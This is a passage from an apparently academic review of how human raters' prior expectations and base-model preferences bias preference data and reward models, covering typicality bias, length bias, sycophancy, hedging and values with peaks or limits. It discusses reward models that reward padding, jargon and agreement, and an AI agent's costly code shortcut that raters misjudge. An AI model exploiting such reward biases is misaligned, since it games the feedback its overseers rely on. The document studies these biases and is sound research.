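Besides shaping the rater's estimate of quality, the prior can itself be the score, on a log scale, if raters follow a particular choice rule. In Markov chain Monte Carlo with people, the chance of choosing A over B is $p(A)/(p(A)+p(B))$, where $p$ is how probable the person finds each option. This is the Bradley–Terry model with $r = \log p$. A psychologist uses the choices to draw samples from $p$, while a developer who trained a reward model on the same choices would recover $\log p$, up to a constant. Dumoulin and colleagues proved this and checked it with a simulated rater whose probabilities had two peaks. After 32,768 comparisons, a small network had learned both.

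Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, explain why people might choose this way. Suppose someone sees two objects, knows that exactly one belongs to a category, and has to say which. Write $p(x)$ for how probable an object is within the category and $g(x)$ for how probable it is outside it. If either object could equally well be the member, Bayes' rule says the probability that it is A is

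$$\frac{p(A)\,g(B)}{p(A)\,g(B) + p(B)\,g(A)}$$

If both objects are equally probable outside the category, $g$ cancels and leaves the rule above. To test the method, Sanborn and Griffiths taught people the sizes of fish from a fish farm, then repeatedly asked them which of two fish came from the farm. The average sizes recovered from their choices matched the averages they had learned, but the recovered sizes tended to be too spread out.

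The same reasoning applies if good answers take the place of fish from the farm. A rater who can't check two answers might choose the one that looks more like the good answers they expect. The score is then $\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is how probable the rater thinks answer $x$ is among good answers, before any evidence about how it turned out. This could produce the preference for familiar text that researchers have measured in preference data. Dumoulin and colleagues show that DPO would then multiply the starting model's probability for each answer by $p(x)^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the rater finds one answer three times as plausible as another, the first answer's probability relative to the second grows by a factor of $3^{10}$, or 59,049.

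This interpretation can fail, for example, if $g$ differs between the two answers. The score is then $\log p(x) - \log g(x)$, so a polite opening that is common in good answers does not raise the score if it is just as common in bad ones.

People may also choose more decisively than the rule assumes. *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin, 2010) allows for this by raising each probability to a power $\gamma$. Someone who finds A three times as probable as B chooses it 75% of the time if $\gamma$ is 1, and 90% of the time if $\gamma$ is 2. The reward model learns $\gamma \log p$, which ranks the answers correctly, but without knowing $\gamma$ we can't tell how much more probable the rater finds one answer than another.

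Length causes a different problem, because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so longer texts are almost always less probable. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated a rater with a language model trained only on long sentences, and it still preferred short sentences to long ones about 97% of the time, whereas real preference data show a slight preference for longer answers. When Dumoulin and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for length, the simulated rater preferred the short sentences only 5% of the time.

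Most importantly, a rater's score may not represent a probability. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) makes this point about the values people assign to options in general. We can always turn a reward model's scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling them to add up to one. In the caveats example, this would give 10 caveats a probability of 55% among the possible numbers from 0 to 10. But that rater believes answers with 10 caveats are good, not that they are common. The prior is in the line they used to estimate quality, and the score is the resulting estimate.

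### When the prior matters little

If a rater can check how good both answers are, $\hat u$ equals $u$, and by the same derivation the reward model learns true quality. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a program checks the answers instead, a bias in the reward is a mistake in how someone specified the check.

Where direct checks are impossible, feedback on earlier answers helps, but how much it helps depends heavily on which answers it covers. Suppose the rater in the caveats example considers both the line and the true curve, but initially thinks the curve is 80 times less likely, the ratio that Lucas and colleagues' model gives for quadratics and rising lines. Suppose also that individual outcomes vary around the average with a standard deviation of 10 points. For answers with 0 to 4 caveats, the line and the curve are so close that a typical outcome favours the curve by a factor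 of only 1.014. The rater would need to see about 310 outcomes before the curve became as likely as the line. At 10 caveats, where the predictions are 62 points apart, a single typical outcome would make the curve more likely than the line.

Real raters probably learn less efficiently than this, since Thompson and Griffiths' arrowhead designers got accurate feedback on every attempt and still moved only part of the way to the best design.

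A prior also does less harm if it suits the answers that the rater judges. Lang and colleagues consider an ideal rater who knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it. Such a rater's estimates would be right on average, even if the rater observed nothing. But training changes the policy. In the example, the starting model wrote 5 caveats on average, close to the range where the rater's line was accurate, and the trained policy writes 9 or 10. The developer could collect new labels on the new answers, but unless the raters also learn how those answers turned out, they will still prefer 10 caveats to 6 with probability 0.96.

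## What preference data and reward models show

Researchers looking for traces of raters' expectations in real preference data have most often studied preferences for predictable text and for long answers. The evidence for both is indirect, because it often doesn't show whether the pattern in the winning answers came from the raters or from the model trained on their labels.

### A preference for predictable text

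After preference training, language models often give nearly the same answer to a repeated prompt, a problem known as mode collapse. A model asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee may keep telling the one about the coffee that got mugged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of this to typicality bias, a tendency of raters to favor familiar text regardless of its quality. They base the idea on psychological findings that people come to like what they have seen before and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better.

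Nobody can look up how familiar a text is to a given rater. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the probability that a base model gives to the text. A base model is a language model that has learned to predict a very large amount of text but has had no further training, so the texts it finds probable should be typical ones. They write the score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = r_{true}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x) + \varepsilon(x)$$

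where $r_{true}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\pi_{ref}$ is the base model, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it has no effect on comparisons.

To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more predictable answer was rated more helpful. They measured predictability as the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). Using the base models Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 and 0.65 respectively, both with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful. With all 28,283 pairs and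 a statistical adjustment for correctness, $\alpha$ was still between 0.46 and 0.49.

This is good evidence, from the ratings themselves rather than a reward model's scores, that people rate predictable answers as more helpful. It is weaker evidence that they like predictability for its own sake, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness and length, and a clear answer may also be easier to predict.

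A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* has no control for quality at all. Five base models each compared 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets, and the researchers counted how often the model gave the higher probability to the preferred answer:

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Agreement with base models |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | people | 52–56% |
| HelpSteer2 | people | 56–61% |
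| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 58–60% |
| Skywork | a mixture | 59–62% |

The margin of error is about two percentage points, so the lowest figure for the summaries, 51.6%, could be due to chance. GPT-4's labels agree with the base models about as often as human labels do, so a preference for typical text in a modern dataset could have come from an AI judge.

Improbable text is often bad text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried and failed to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. When they made a model's word choices more random, the stories became less predictable, but one of the four they checked contradicted itself. When they instead paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, two of the four less predictable ones had breaks in logic. The researchers read all eight pairs without knowing which story was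 which and preferred the more predictable one in six. Eight pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show how a sensible preference for coherence could look like a bias toward the familiar.

### How the bias would narrow a policy

Whatever the source of $\alpha$, we can work out what it would do to a policy. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Zhang and colleagues treat the base model as the starting model and substitute their formula for $r$:

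$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{true}(x,y)}{\beta}\right) \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\right)$$

The last factor equals $\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)^{\alpha/\beta}$, so

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{true}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With no bias the exponent is 1, and equally good answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model. With any positive $\alpha$ the exponent is greater than 1, which makes probable answers more probable and improbable ones rarer. Suppose a base model knows five equally good jokes, and $\alpha$ is 0.57:

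| Joke | Base model | Policy, $\beta = 1$ (exponent 1.57) | Policy, $\beta = 0.1$ (exponent 6.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 36% | 73% |
| B | 25% | 27% | 21% |
| C | 20% | 19% | 5% |
| D | 15% | 12% | 0.7% |
| E | 10% | 6% | 0.05% |

With the weaker penalty, the policy tells joke A almost three quarters of the time, although nobody thinks it is better than the others.

This calculation overstates the effect, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer while the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 is for the average per token. If each joke is 20 tokens long, its average log-probability is a twentieth of the total, so the exponent for $\beta = 0.1$ is $1 + 0.57/(0.1 \times 20)$, or about 1.29. Joke A then rises only from 30% to 33%. The bias still favors Joke A, but the measured $\alpha$ alone does not explain a collapse onto one joke.

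Zhang and colleagues also found that asking a trained model for several answers together with their probabilities restored much of the variety. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. The model could evidently still produce other answers, but this result doesn't show whether raters or something else had narrowed the range of its usual answers.

### Other causes of uniform writing

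If typicality bias in the labels were the main cause of mode collapse, most of the narrowing should happen when a model learns from preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, as they learned first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then from preferences by DPO. They measured how surprising each version's stories were to a base model from the other family. Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token after supervised fine-tuning and 24.0% less after DPO. For OLMo-2 the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. By this measure, nearly all the change happened before the models saw any preference labels, although earlier preference-trained models may have written some of the examples these models imitated.

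Other models show a different pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The paper also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Those stories are a more specific explanation for the habit than a general human liking for the familiar.

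*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a model was asked to choose evenly among options, more than 94% of its responses were the same option. The paper attributes this to training that teaches models to follow instructions. Typicality bias would also lead a model to favor one of several equally good options, so this result alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

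Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether training changes which stories a model prefers. Each version of a model was given 200 pairs of stories by the other model family and assigned a probability that one was better. The researchers estimated how much this probability depended on predictability, with length held constant. If models absorb typicality bias from preference labels, they should favor predictable stories more strongly after training. The estimated preference did not grow by as much as one percentage point in any trained version, though the data are also consistent with growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

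This is evidence against a large effect on the models' judgements, but it does not test the labels directly. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the study used ten writing prompts. DPO also adjusts the probabilities a model gives to its own answers, and those could change without affecting which of two stories the model picks as better when asked.

Models can also be too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, or how similar they are on average, and divide that by the same figure for people. The model is too uniform if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. In the joke example, two draws match 22.5% of the time for the base model and 58% of the time for the narrowest policy, so the policy's ratio to the base model is 2.6.

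On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four models tested started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some wrote more varied programs than people do. Further fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios toward 1 from both sides. In a separate experiment, small networks that learned artificial languages without any preference labels also became too uniform in some cases and too varied in others.

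Preference labels are therefore not necessary for mode collapse. But Skobelev and colleagues do not show that typicality bias is absent, because they compare models with people, not with the base model. A policy's outputs could be less varied than its base model's and still more varied than people's. The errors they study also shrink as a model gets more examples of the target, unlike a bias that raters share.

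### Length and detail

A preference for long answers fits the laboratory findings more closely. Like the rater who has only seen programs with up to a dozen comments, someone used to short answers could expect extra detail to help even when an answer is already too long.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, allows for all three causes of length bias distinguished earlier: raters' tastes, raters' inferences and the reward model's learning. It suggests that raters may use a "longer is better" heuristic when they are tired, don't care, or find an answer hard to evaluate. This would resemble a prior that raters use instead of checking the answer, but the paper does not measure the effect.

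Not all human preference data show a preference for longer answers. In the two large datasets of user ratings and votes described earlier, longer answers did better with other measured features held constant. In HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra found that preferred answers were only slightly longer on average, and that length alone could not distinguish them from rejected ones. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no preference for longer answers in its human feedback, but cautions that people might still prefer them in general. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preference is independent of length, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

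Reward models tend to score long answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the longer answer always scores higher. Some of these models had received training intended to remove length bias. But longer answers may sometimes deserve their higher scores, so these correlations don't show how much of the preference is mistaken.

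In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people's preferences with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges, using the same pairs of answers. To make each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to increase one feature, such as length, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Because both versions had been rewritten, the comparison mainly reflected the feature. People judged 100 pairs for each of five features, and the majority of three judgements decided each pair.

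The models preferred the longer version in about 60% of pairs. Across all five features, their choices conflicted with the human majority 39% of the time. On average, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so people slightly disliked the exaggerated features that the model rewarded.

Reward models evidently exaggerate some human preferences and reproduce others. They favored jargon and vague claims much more than people did, but favored lists about as much. They were also close to people on sycophancy. People chose the agreeing answer about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time.

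To look for the source, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer used a list, it was labeled as preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model could turn such small imbalances into a general rule. The researchers call these labels human, but the pairs come from the Skywork dataset, which *Verbalized Sampling* describes as a mixture of human and other labels. The imbalances may therefore not all come from people.

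In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning in their experiments. They traced the length bias mainly to reward models, which were easily influenced by length imbalances in the preference data.

These studies suggest that much of the excess length comes from the reward model. They don't rule out that raters also apply "more detail is better" too broadly, because Bharadwaj and colleagues' conditions made this error unlikely. People compared two versions of an answer to a short question and had to justify their choice in writing. The longer version was often padded with redundant phrases, which are easy to spot next to the original. A rater may dislike padding and still overvalue real detail in a long technical answer that they can't check. To test this, researchers would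 have to add real detail in steps until well after it stops helping. They could then see whether raters who learn how each answer turned out stop preferring longer answers at an earlier step than raters who don't.

Developers can also build the same assumption into training without raters. Some replace the reward model with a written list of criteria. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer answers met more of these criteria, and the trained model's answers grew longer.

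### What the base model contributes

Since a reward model is usually a modified copy of a language model, it also starts with that model's preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of language model affects the scores. The researchers studied ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer. One developer had trained one reward model on Llama and another on Gemma with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

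The researchers measured the difference more systematically with a list of 263 words that psychologists associate with either agency (individual achievement) or communion (relationships with others). Across 27 positive prompts, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed with 27 negative prompts, such as those asking for the worst thing ever. The ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma models included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models.

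The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original language models, before reward-model training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, with identical labels and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

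These experiments are strong evidence against treating a reward model's scores as a record of what its raters wanted. Because the labels were the same, differences between raters cannot explain the gap. If a base model's probabilities carry over into a reward model's scores, those scores could show typicality bias even if the raters did not. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the bias directly from people's ratings rather than from a reward model's scores.

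Christian and colleagues' results can explain raters' apparent biases only to a limited extent. The results concern one-word answers and mainly two kinds of value, and the reward models the team trained itself had only 2 to 3 billion parameters. The method also detects a bias only if base models differ in it. If every base model favored long answers equally, comparing Llama with Gemma would not reveal that bias. A bias from pretraining may also come from people, since base models learn largely from text that people wrote.

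Comparisons between existing reward models are harder to interpret because both their base models and their labels differ. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models' scores with people's answers to opinion questions. Overall agreement with respondents depended mainly on the model, and on one dataset it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the models were fairly consistent in which demographic groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. That consistency could come from similar raters, similar pretraining text, or both.

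### Separating raters from base models

Christian and colleagues kept the labels fixed and changed the base model. To measure the raters' contribution, researchers would also have to keep the base model fixed and change the raters' expectations. Comparing existing groups of raters would not be enough, because nearly everyone may expect a rising line. León-Villagrá and Lucas found with falling and rising lines that recent practice can shift what people expect, so an experimenter could randomly assign raters to practise on examples where quality keeps rising with some feature or examples where it peaks and then falls. Both groups would then label the same unfamiliar answers, and the experimenter would use each group's labels to train a reward model from each of two base models.

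The table gives invented results for such an experiment. Each number is the score for an answer with ten caveats minus the score for one with six.

| What raters practised on | Base model 1 | Base model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality that keeps rising | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Quality that peaks, then falls | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Here the raters' practice changes the difference by 0.8 with either base model, and the choice of base model changes it by 0.4 with either group of raters. If the bias came only from the base model, the two rows would be the same. A third set of reward models, trained on labels from known outcomes, would show how much bias remains when no rater has to guess. The experimenter should also measure each rater's expectations with a function-learning task before labelling starts, to check whether raters with stronger expectations produce more biased labels.

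None of the studies described here measured raters' expectations about how a feature relates to quality and then trained a reward model on the same raters' labels. Only the laboratory studies measured such expectations, and they trained no reward models. The claim that a prior over functions passes from raters into reward models therefore still depends on the derivation.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for a related problem, the effect of raters' distress on their labels. They would give models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. Their planned pilot compares three versions of one open model from successive stages of training. They have not yet collected data, and they say the pilot would only test whether the measurements work. To show that raters' distress caused any differences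 in the answers, they would need records of individual raters or controlled labelling experiments.

They also identify a weakness in the usual way of evaluating reward models, which is to check their agreement with labels held back from training. If the same raters supplied those labels, a model that has learned their bias will score well. The same problem arises with a shared prior. However, distress should make labels drift as a rater works, whereas a prior should affect even the first label and matter most for answers unlike those the rater has seen before.

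The experiment with two groups of raters could probably be fairly small. Christian and colleagues' smallest training runs used 13,000 preference pairs. The base model has more influence when there are so few labels, so both groups' reward models would have to be trained from the same base.

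## Which values can pass through feedback

The value in the caveats example has a peak, since caveats help up to a point and then get in the way. Other values have different shapes: people want some things without limit, treat certain limits as absolute, and want other things only in some circumstances. Raters who expect quality to rise in a straight line as a feature increases will probably judge some of these values well and others badly, and the reward model may then simplify whatever the labels contain. Researchers have measured parts of this process for a few shapes, but the full path from rater to reward model has only been inferred.

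### What a reward model finds simple

The last layer of a reward model usually calculates the score as a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers extract from the answer. If length is one of those features, the simplest way to use it is to give it a single weight, which makes longer answers always better or always worse. To learn that length helps only up to 300 words, the network has to construct another feature, and the labels have to cover enough answers on both sides of 300 words for that feature to improve the fit. We should therefore expect reward models to lean towards one-directional rules unless the labels contradict them.

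*One Bias After Another* offers indirect evidence. The paper identifies the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates long correct answers from short ones, then removes it. This reduced the length bias, and the same method worked for biases about hedging and answer order, but it did not work well for sycophancy or for a preference for particular models' writing styles. Several biases therefore behave roughly like a single weight on a simple feature, while others depend more on context. This result describes how trained reward models represent their biases, but it doesn't show that training prefers a simple rule to a complicated one that fits the labels equally well.

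Correcting one simple rule may strengthen another. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, reward models typically rely on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality, so if a correction blocks training pressure on length, that pressure may shift to another feature.

### More is better, or a right amount

A translation should preserve as much of the original's meaning as possible. Raters who expect more accuracy to always be better are right about this value, and a reward model is right to give accuracy a single positive weight. The main remaining risk is that the model gives accuracy too much or too little weight relative to other qualities, such as fluency. Comparing a perfect translation with a poor one reveals little about the right balance, so a developer would need pairs that match a clumsy but accurate translation with a smooth one that contains a mistake.

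Even here, the wording of the question could affect how accurately raters answer. "Which translation preserves more of the meaning?" is about a quantity that rises with quality, while "Which has more errors?" is about one that falls as quality rises. Preschoolers found falling relations much harder to learn. Nobody has shown that adult raters make more mistakes with the second wording, but it would be easy to test.

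People rated a moderately warm chatbot higher than a cold or very warm one in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal (−1) to very warm and eager for a relationship (+1). For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday and rated how engaging and likeable it was. Ratings peaked at 0.5 and fell for the warmest version.

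People can evidently recognise too much warmth when they experience it. But these participants each rated the version in front of them, so they did not have to extrapolate. A rater's prior should matter more when they have only used cool and moderately warm chatbots and have to guess whether even more warmth would serve users well.

A simple reward model could miss the peak even if every label were correct. Suppose the value of warmth $x$ is $-(x-0.5)^2$, and developers compare all five versions with each other:

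| Warmth | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −2.25 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The warmer version is better in eight of the ten pairs. The versions at 0 and 1 tie, and the cooler version is better only when 0.5 is compared with 1. The best-fitting straight line through the five values rises by 1 for each unit of warmth, so a reward model with a single weight would rank the warmest version first. Developers need many comparisons near and beyond the peak to reveal it, so they must deliberately generate answers that are too warm.

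Without such comparisons, correcting for length may reverse the weight a reward model gives to length without teaching it when length is useful. *One Bias After Another* tested reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing wrong answers with correct answers of similar length and with correct answers padded from an average of 171 words to 477. An older model could barely tell right from wrong when the lengths were similar, but it usually chose the padded correct answer over the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, picked the correct answer less often when it was padded.

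### A limit that must not be crossed

Raters' prior expectations matter when a value depends on a limit they cannot see. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to write public case reports. Each added detail about a patient makes a report more useful to other doctors, but enough details together reveal who the patient is. A rater who has only seen safe reports may expect more detail to keep making them better, because the point at which a stranger could identify the patient is probably not visible to the rater. If the hospital gives raters a clear rule, such as never printing a date of birth, they can check reports against it without relying on their expectations.

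The reward model adds a different problem, because the Bradley–Terry model turns a prohibition into a finite penalty that other qualities can outweigh. Suppose raters reject a report that identifies the patient in 999 of 1,000 comparisons with an otherwise equal report. The score difference is then $\ln 999$, or about 6.9. If each useful detail adds 0.5 to the score, 14 more useful details add 7.0, so a report that has them and identifies the patient scores higher than the safe one, even though the raters might have rejected it every time.

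These numbers are invented, but the logic applies to any finite score that adds up separate features. Two kinds of comparison would help. Pairs of reports just on either side of the limit would show where it lies, provided someone first tries to identify the patients and tells the raters the result. Pairs in which the report that crosses the limit is better in every other way would show that extra details don't make up for crossing it. The penalty would still be finite, but training would have to make it larger than any advantage in those pairs.

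### A value that holds under a condition

An answer should express doubt when it is likely to be wrong and be direct when it is right. *One Bias After Another* tested whether reward models favor such answers by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A good reward model would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five models tested scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer by an average of 22.6%.

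After the researchers removed the direction associated with hedging, each model scored direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the original answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where it had ranked them wrongly. The models had apparently encoded something about when hedging is appropriate, but a general penalty on hedging had masked it. The experiment doesn't show whether that penalty came from raters or from the models' own learning.

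If raters expect a feature to count the same way in every answer, their labels could teach a reward model to favor direct answers even when they are wrong. A reward model could also learn this from faultless labels. Suppose raters prefer the direct version of a correct answer 80% of the time and the hedged version of a wrong answer 80% of the time. If 90% of the pairs concern correct answers, the direct version wins 74% of all comparisons ($0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2$). A reward model with one weight for hedging would predict 74% for every pair, including pairs of wrong answers, where the true figure is 20%. To show that the preference depends on correctness, developers would need similar numbers of correct and wrong answers, each in a direct and a hedged version, and raters who know which answers are wrong.

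### Harm that compounds

An AI agent might take a shortcut in a program that saves 30 hours now but makes later changes harder. Suppose the shortcut creates one hour of extra work in the first month, and the extra work grows by 20% a month. A rater who has seen 1 extra hour in the first month and 1.2 in the second, and assumes the extra work will keep growing by 0.2 hours a month, will expect a total of about 25 hours over the year and judge the shortcut worthwhile. The actual total is about 40 hours, so the shortcut was a mistake.

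This error has better laboratory support than most of the others. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* estimated coronavirus case numbers for each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

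Expert raters might not do better, since *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites evidence of the bias among people with advanced mathematical education. Warning raters may not be enough. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83% and 91% of those asked about case numbers expected other people to underestimate the numbers, yet participants underestimated them too. Describing growth by its doubling time reduced the error, so raters might judge the shortcut better if told that its monthly cost doubles about every four months.

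The reward model's simplicity matters less here because the label already contains the mistake, so even a perfectly flexible network would learn to favor the shortcut. The most informative comparison would be between two projects after a year, one with the shortcut and one without.

Kirk and colleagues measured a delayed effect of this general kind. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder about the conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Labels from a single session would not reflect either change. However, four weeks of data can't show whether the attachment keeps growing. The relationship-seeking versions also did no measurable harm to participants' emotional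 and social health.

### Learners that share human similarities

The rater's prior has mostly appeared as a source of error, but a machine that shares people's expectations might also learn their values from less feedback. Someone who disapproves of stealing candy will probably disapprove of stealing a purse. A machine can infer the second judgment from the first only if it treats the two actions as similar.

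This idea was tested by Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They described a learner by its kernel, which here records how similar it takes each pair of actions to be. Take a new action that is equally similar to two actions whose ratings, $y_1$ and $y_2$, the learner already knows. With some simplifying assumptions, the learner predicts a rating of

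$$\hat y = \frac{s\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1+t}$$

where $s$ is the new action's similarity to each known action and $t$ is the similarity between the known actions. Suppose a person gives both known actions −30, and sees similarities of $s = 0.6$ and $t = 0.5$. The prediction for the new action is −24. A machine that puts $s$ at 0.2 predicts only −8. If it instead has the right $s$ but puts $t$ at 0.9, it predicts about −19, so an equally large mistake about the known actions does less damage.

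The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office." People rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten values, including morality, fairness and honesty, and judged how similar the actions were to each other. The researchers also collected similarity judgements from a range of language models and gave each set of judgements to a simple learning program. Over 1,000 steps, the program chose among 10 actions at a time, drawn from 25 of the 50, and received a noisy version of the human rating. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

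For nine of the ten values, the program did better on the new actions when the language model's similarities matched people's more closely. Among these nine, the rank correlation between this match and the average rating of the chosen actions was .63 for morality and lowest for enjoyability, at .23. The exception was difficulty, where human-like similarities did not help, perhaps because difficulty varies from person to person. For morality, the correlation rose to .77 when the researchers counted only similarities between practised and new actions, as one would expect from the formula.

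A control experiment showed that whether human similarities work better depends on the reward. When the program had to choose moral actions, human similarities earned it an average rating of 80, compared with 44 for similarities based on the length of the descriptions. But the length-based similarities did better, 80 to 70, when the reward was the length itself.

This is good evidence that human-like similarities help a learner extend values to new cases, but weaker evidence that it needs fewer examples, because the program tried each of the 25 actions 40 times on average over 1,000 steps. Wynn and colleagues measured learning speed only in simulations, where more human-like programs did learn faster. The similarities in those simulations came from the values themselves, so a program with a perfect match already had much of the information it was supposed to learn. Learning was also not always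 safer, since programs with more human-like similarities chose slightly more bad actions while learning four of the ten values, including morality. Large language models that played the game in text form chose so few immoral actions that the task could hardly distinguish them.

Later work suggests that training a modern model on one value tends to strengthen other values that the model represents similarly. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time, using 4,000 preference pairs for each. They then measured how each training run changed the model's adherence to 66 values in scenarios where two values conflict. Similarity between a model's internal activity when applying two values predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other,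 with a correlation of .45, while similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted it, with a correlation of .05.

A developer who collects labels about one value may therefore change others in ways that the first value's description doesn't suggest. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that models trained to be more empathetic can become more likely to promote conspiracy theories. The models represented the values in similar ways, but the study didn't compare these representations with people's, so it didn't test whether human-like representations work better.

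### Is the prior part of what people value?

Wynn and colleagues' results support a serious objection to removing the rater's prior. The same minds that expect rising lines also formed the raters' values. Nobody has a ready-made verdict on every case, so people judge new ones by extending what they already care about, and their inductive biases determine how. On this view, there may be no separate fact about what they value that could make the extension wrong. A reward model without the human prior would still have to generalise, and might do so as badly as the program that rated moral actions by the length of their descriptions.

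The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that machines can learn human values only because evolution compressed motivation into a few dimensions. Its author estimates that learning values with 10 dimensions instead of 1,000 would take roughly 200 times fewer demonstrations. If the post is right, a bias towards simple patterns could help make values learnable. A commenter objected that a single direction for "goodness" inside a model depends on everything else the model has learned about goodness, so finding one doesn't show that goodness is simple.

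The reply to the main objection is that a preference label mixes what a person wants with what they think will happen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate the two. Let $U(s)$ be how good an outcome $s$ is by the person's own standards. The person's judgement before the outcome is known, and a judgement based on a model of the world, are then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

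where $b$ is what the person believes about the outcome and $P$ is what the world model predicts, independently of what the AI system told the person. The values in $U$ are the same in both. A prior that shapes $U$ may deserve respect, but a prior that makes $b$ inaccurate leads people away from what they themselves want.

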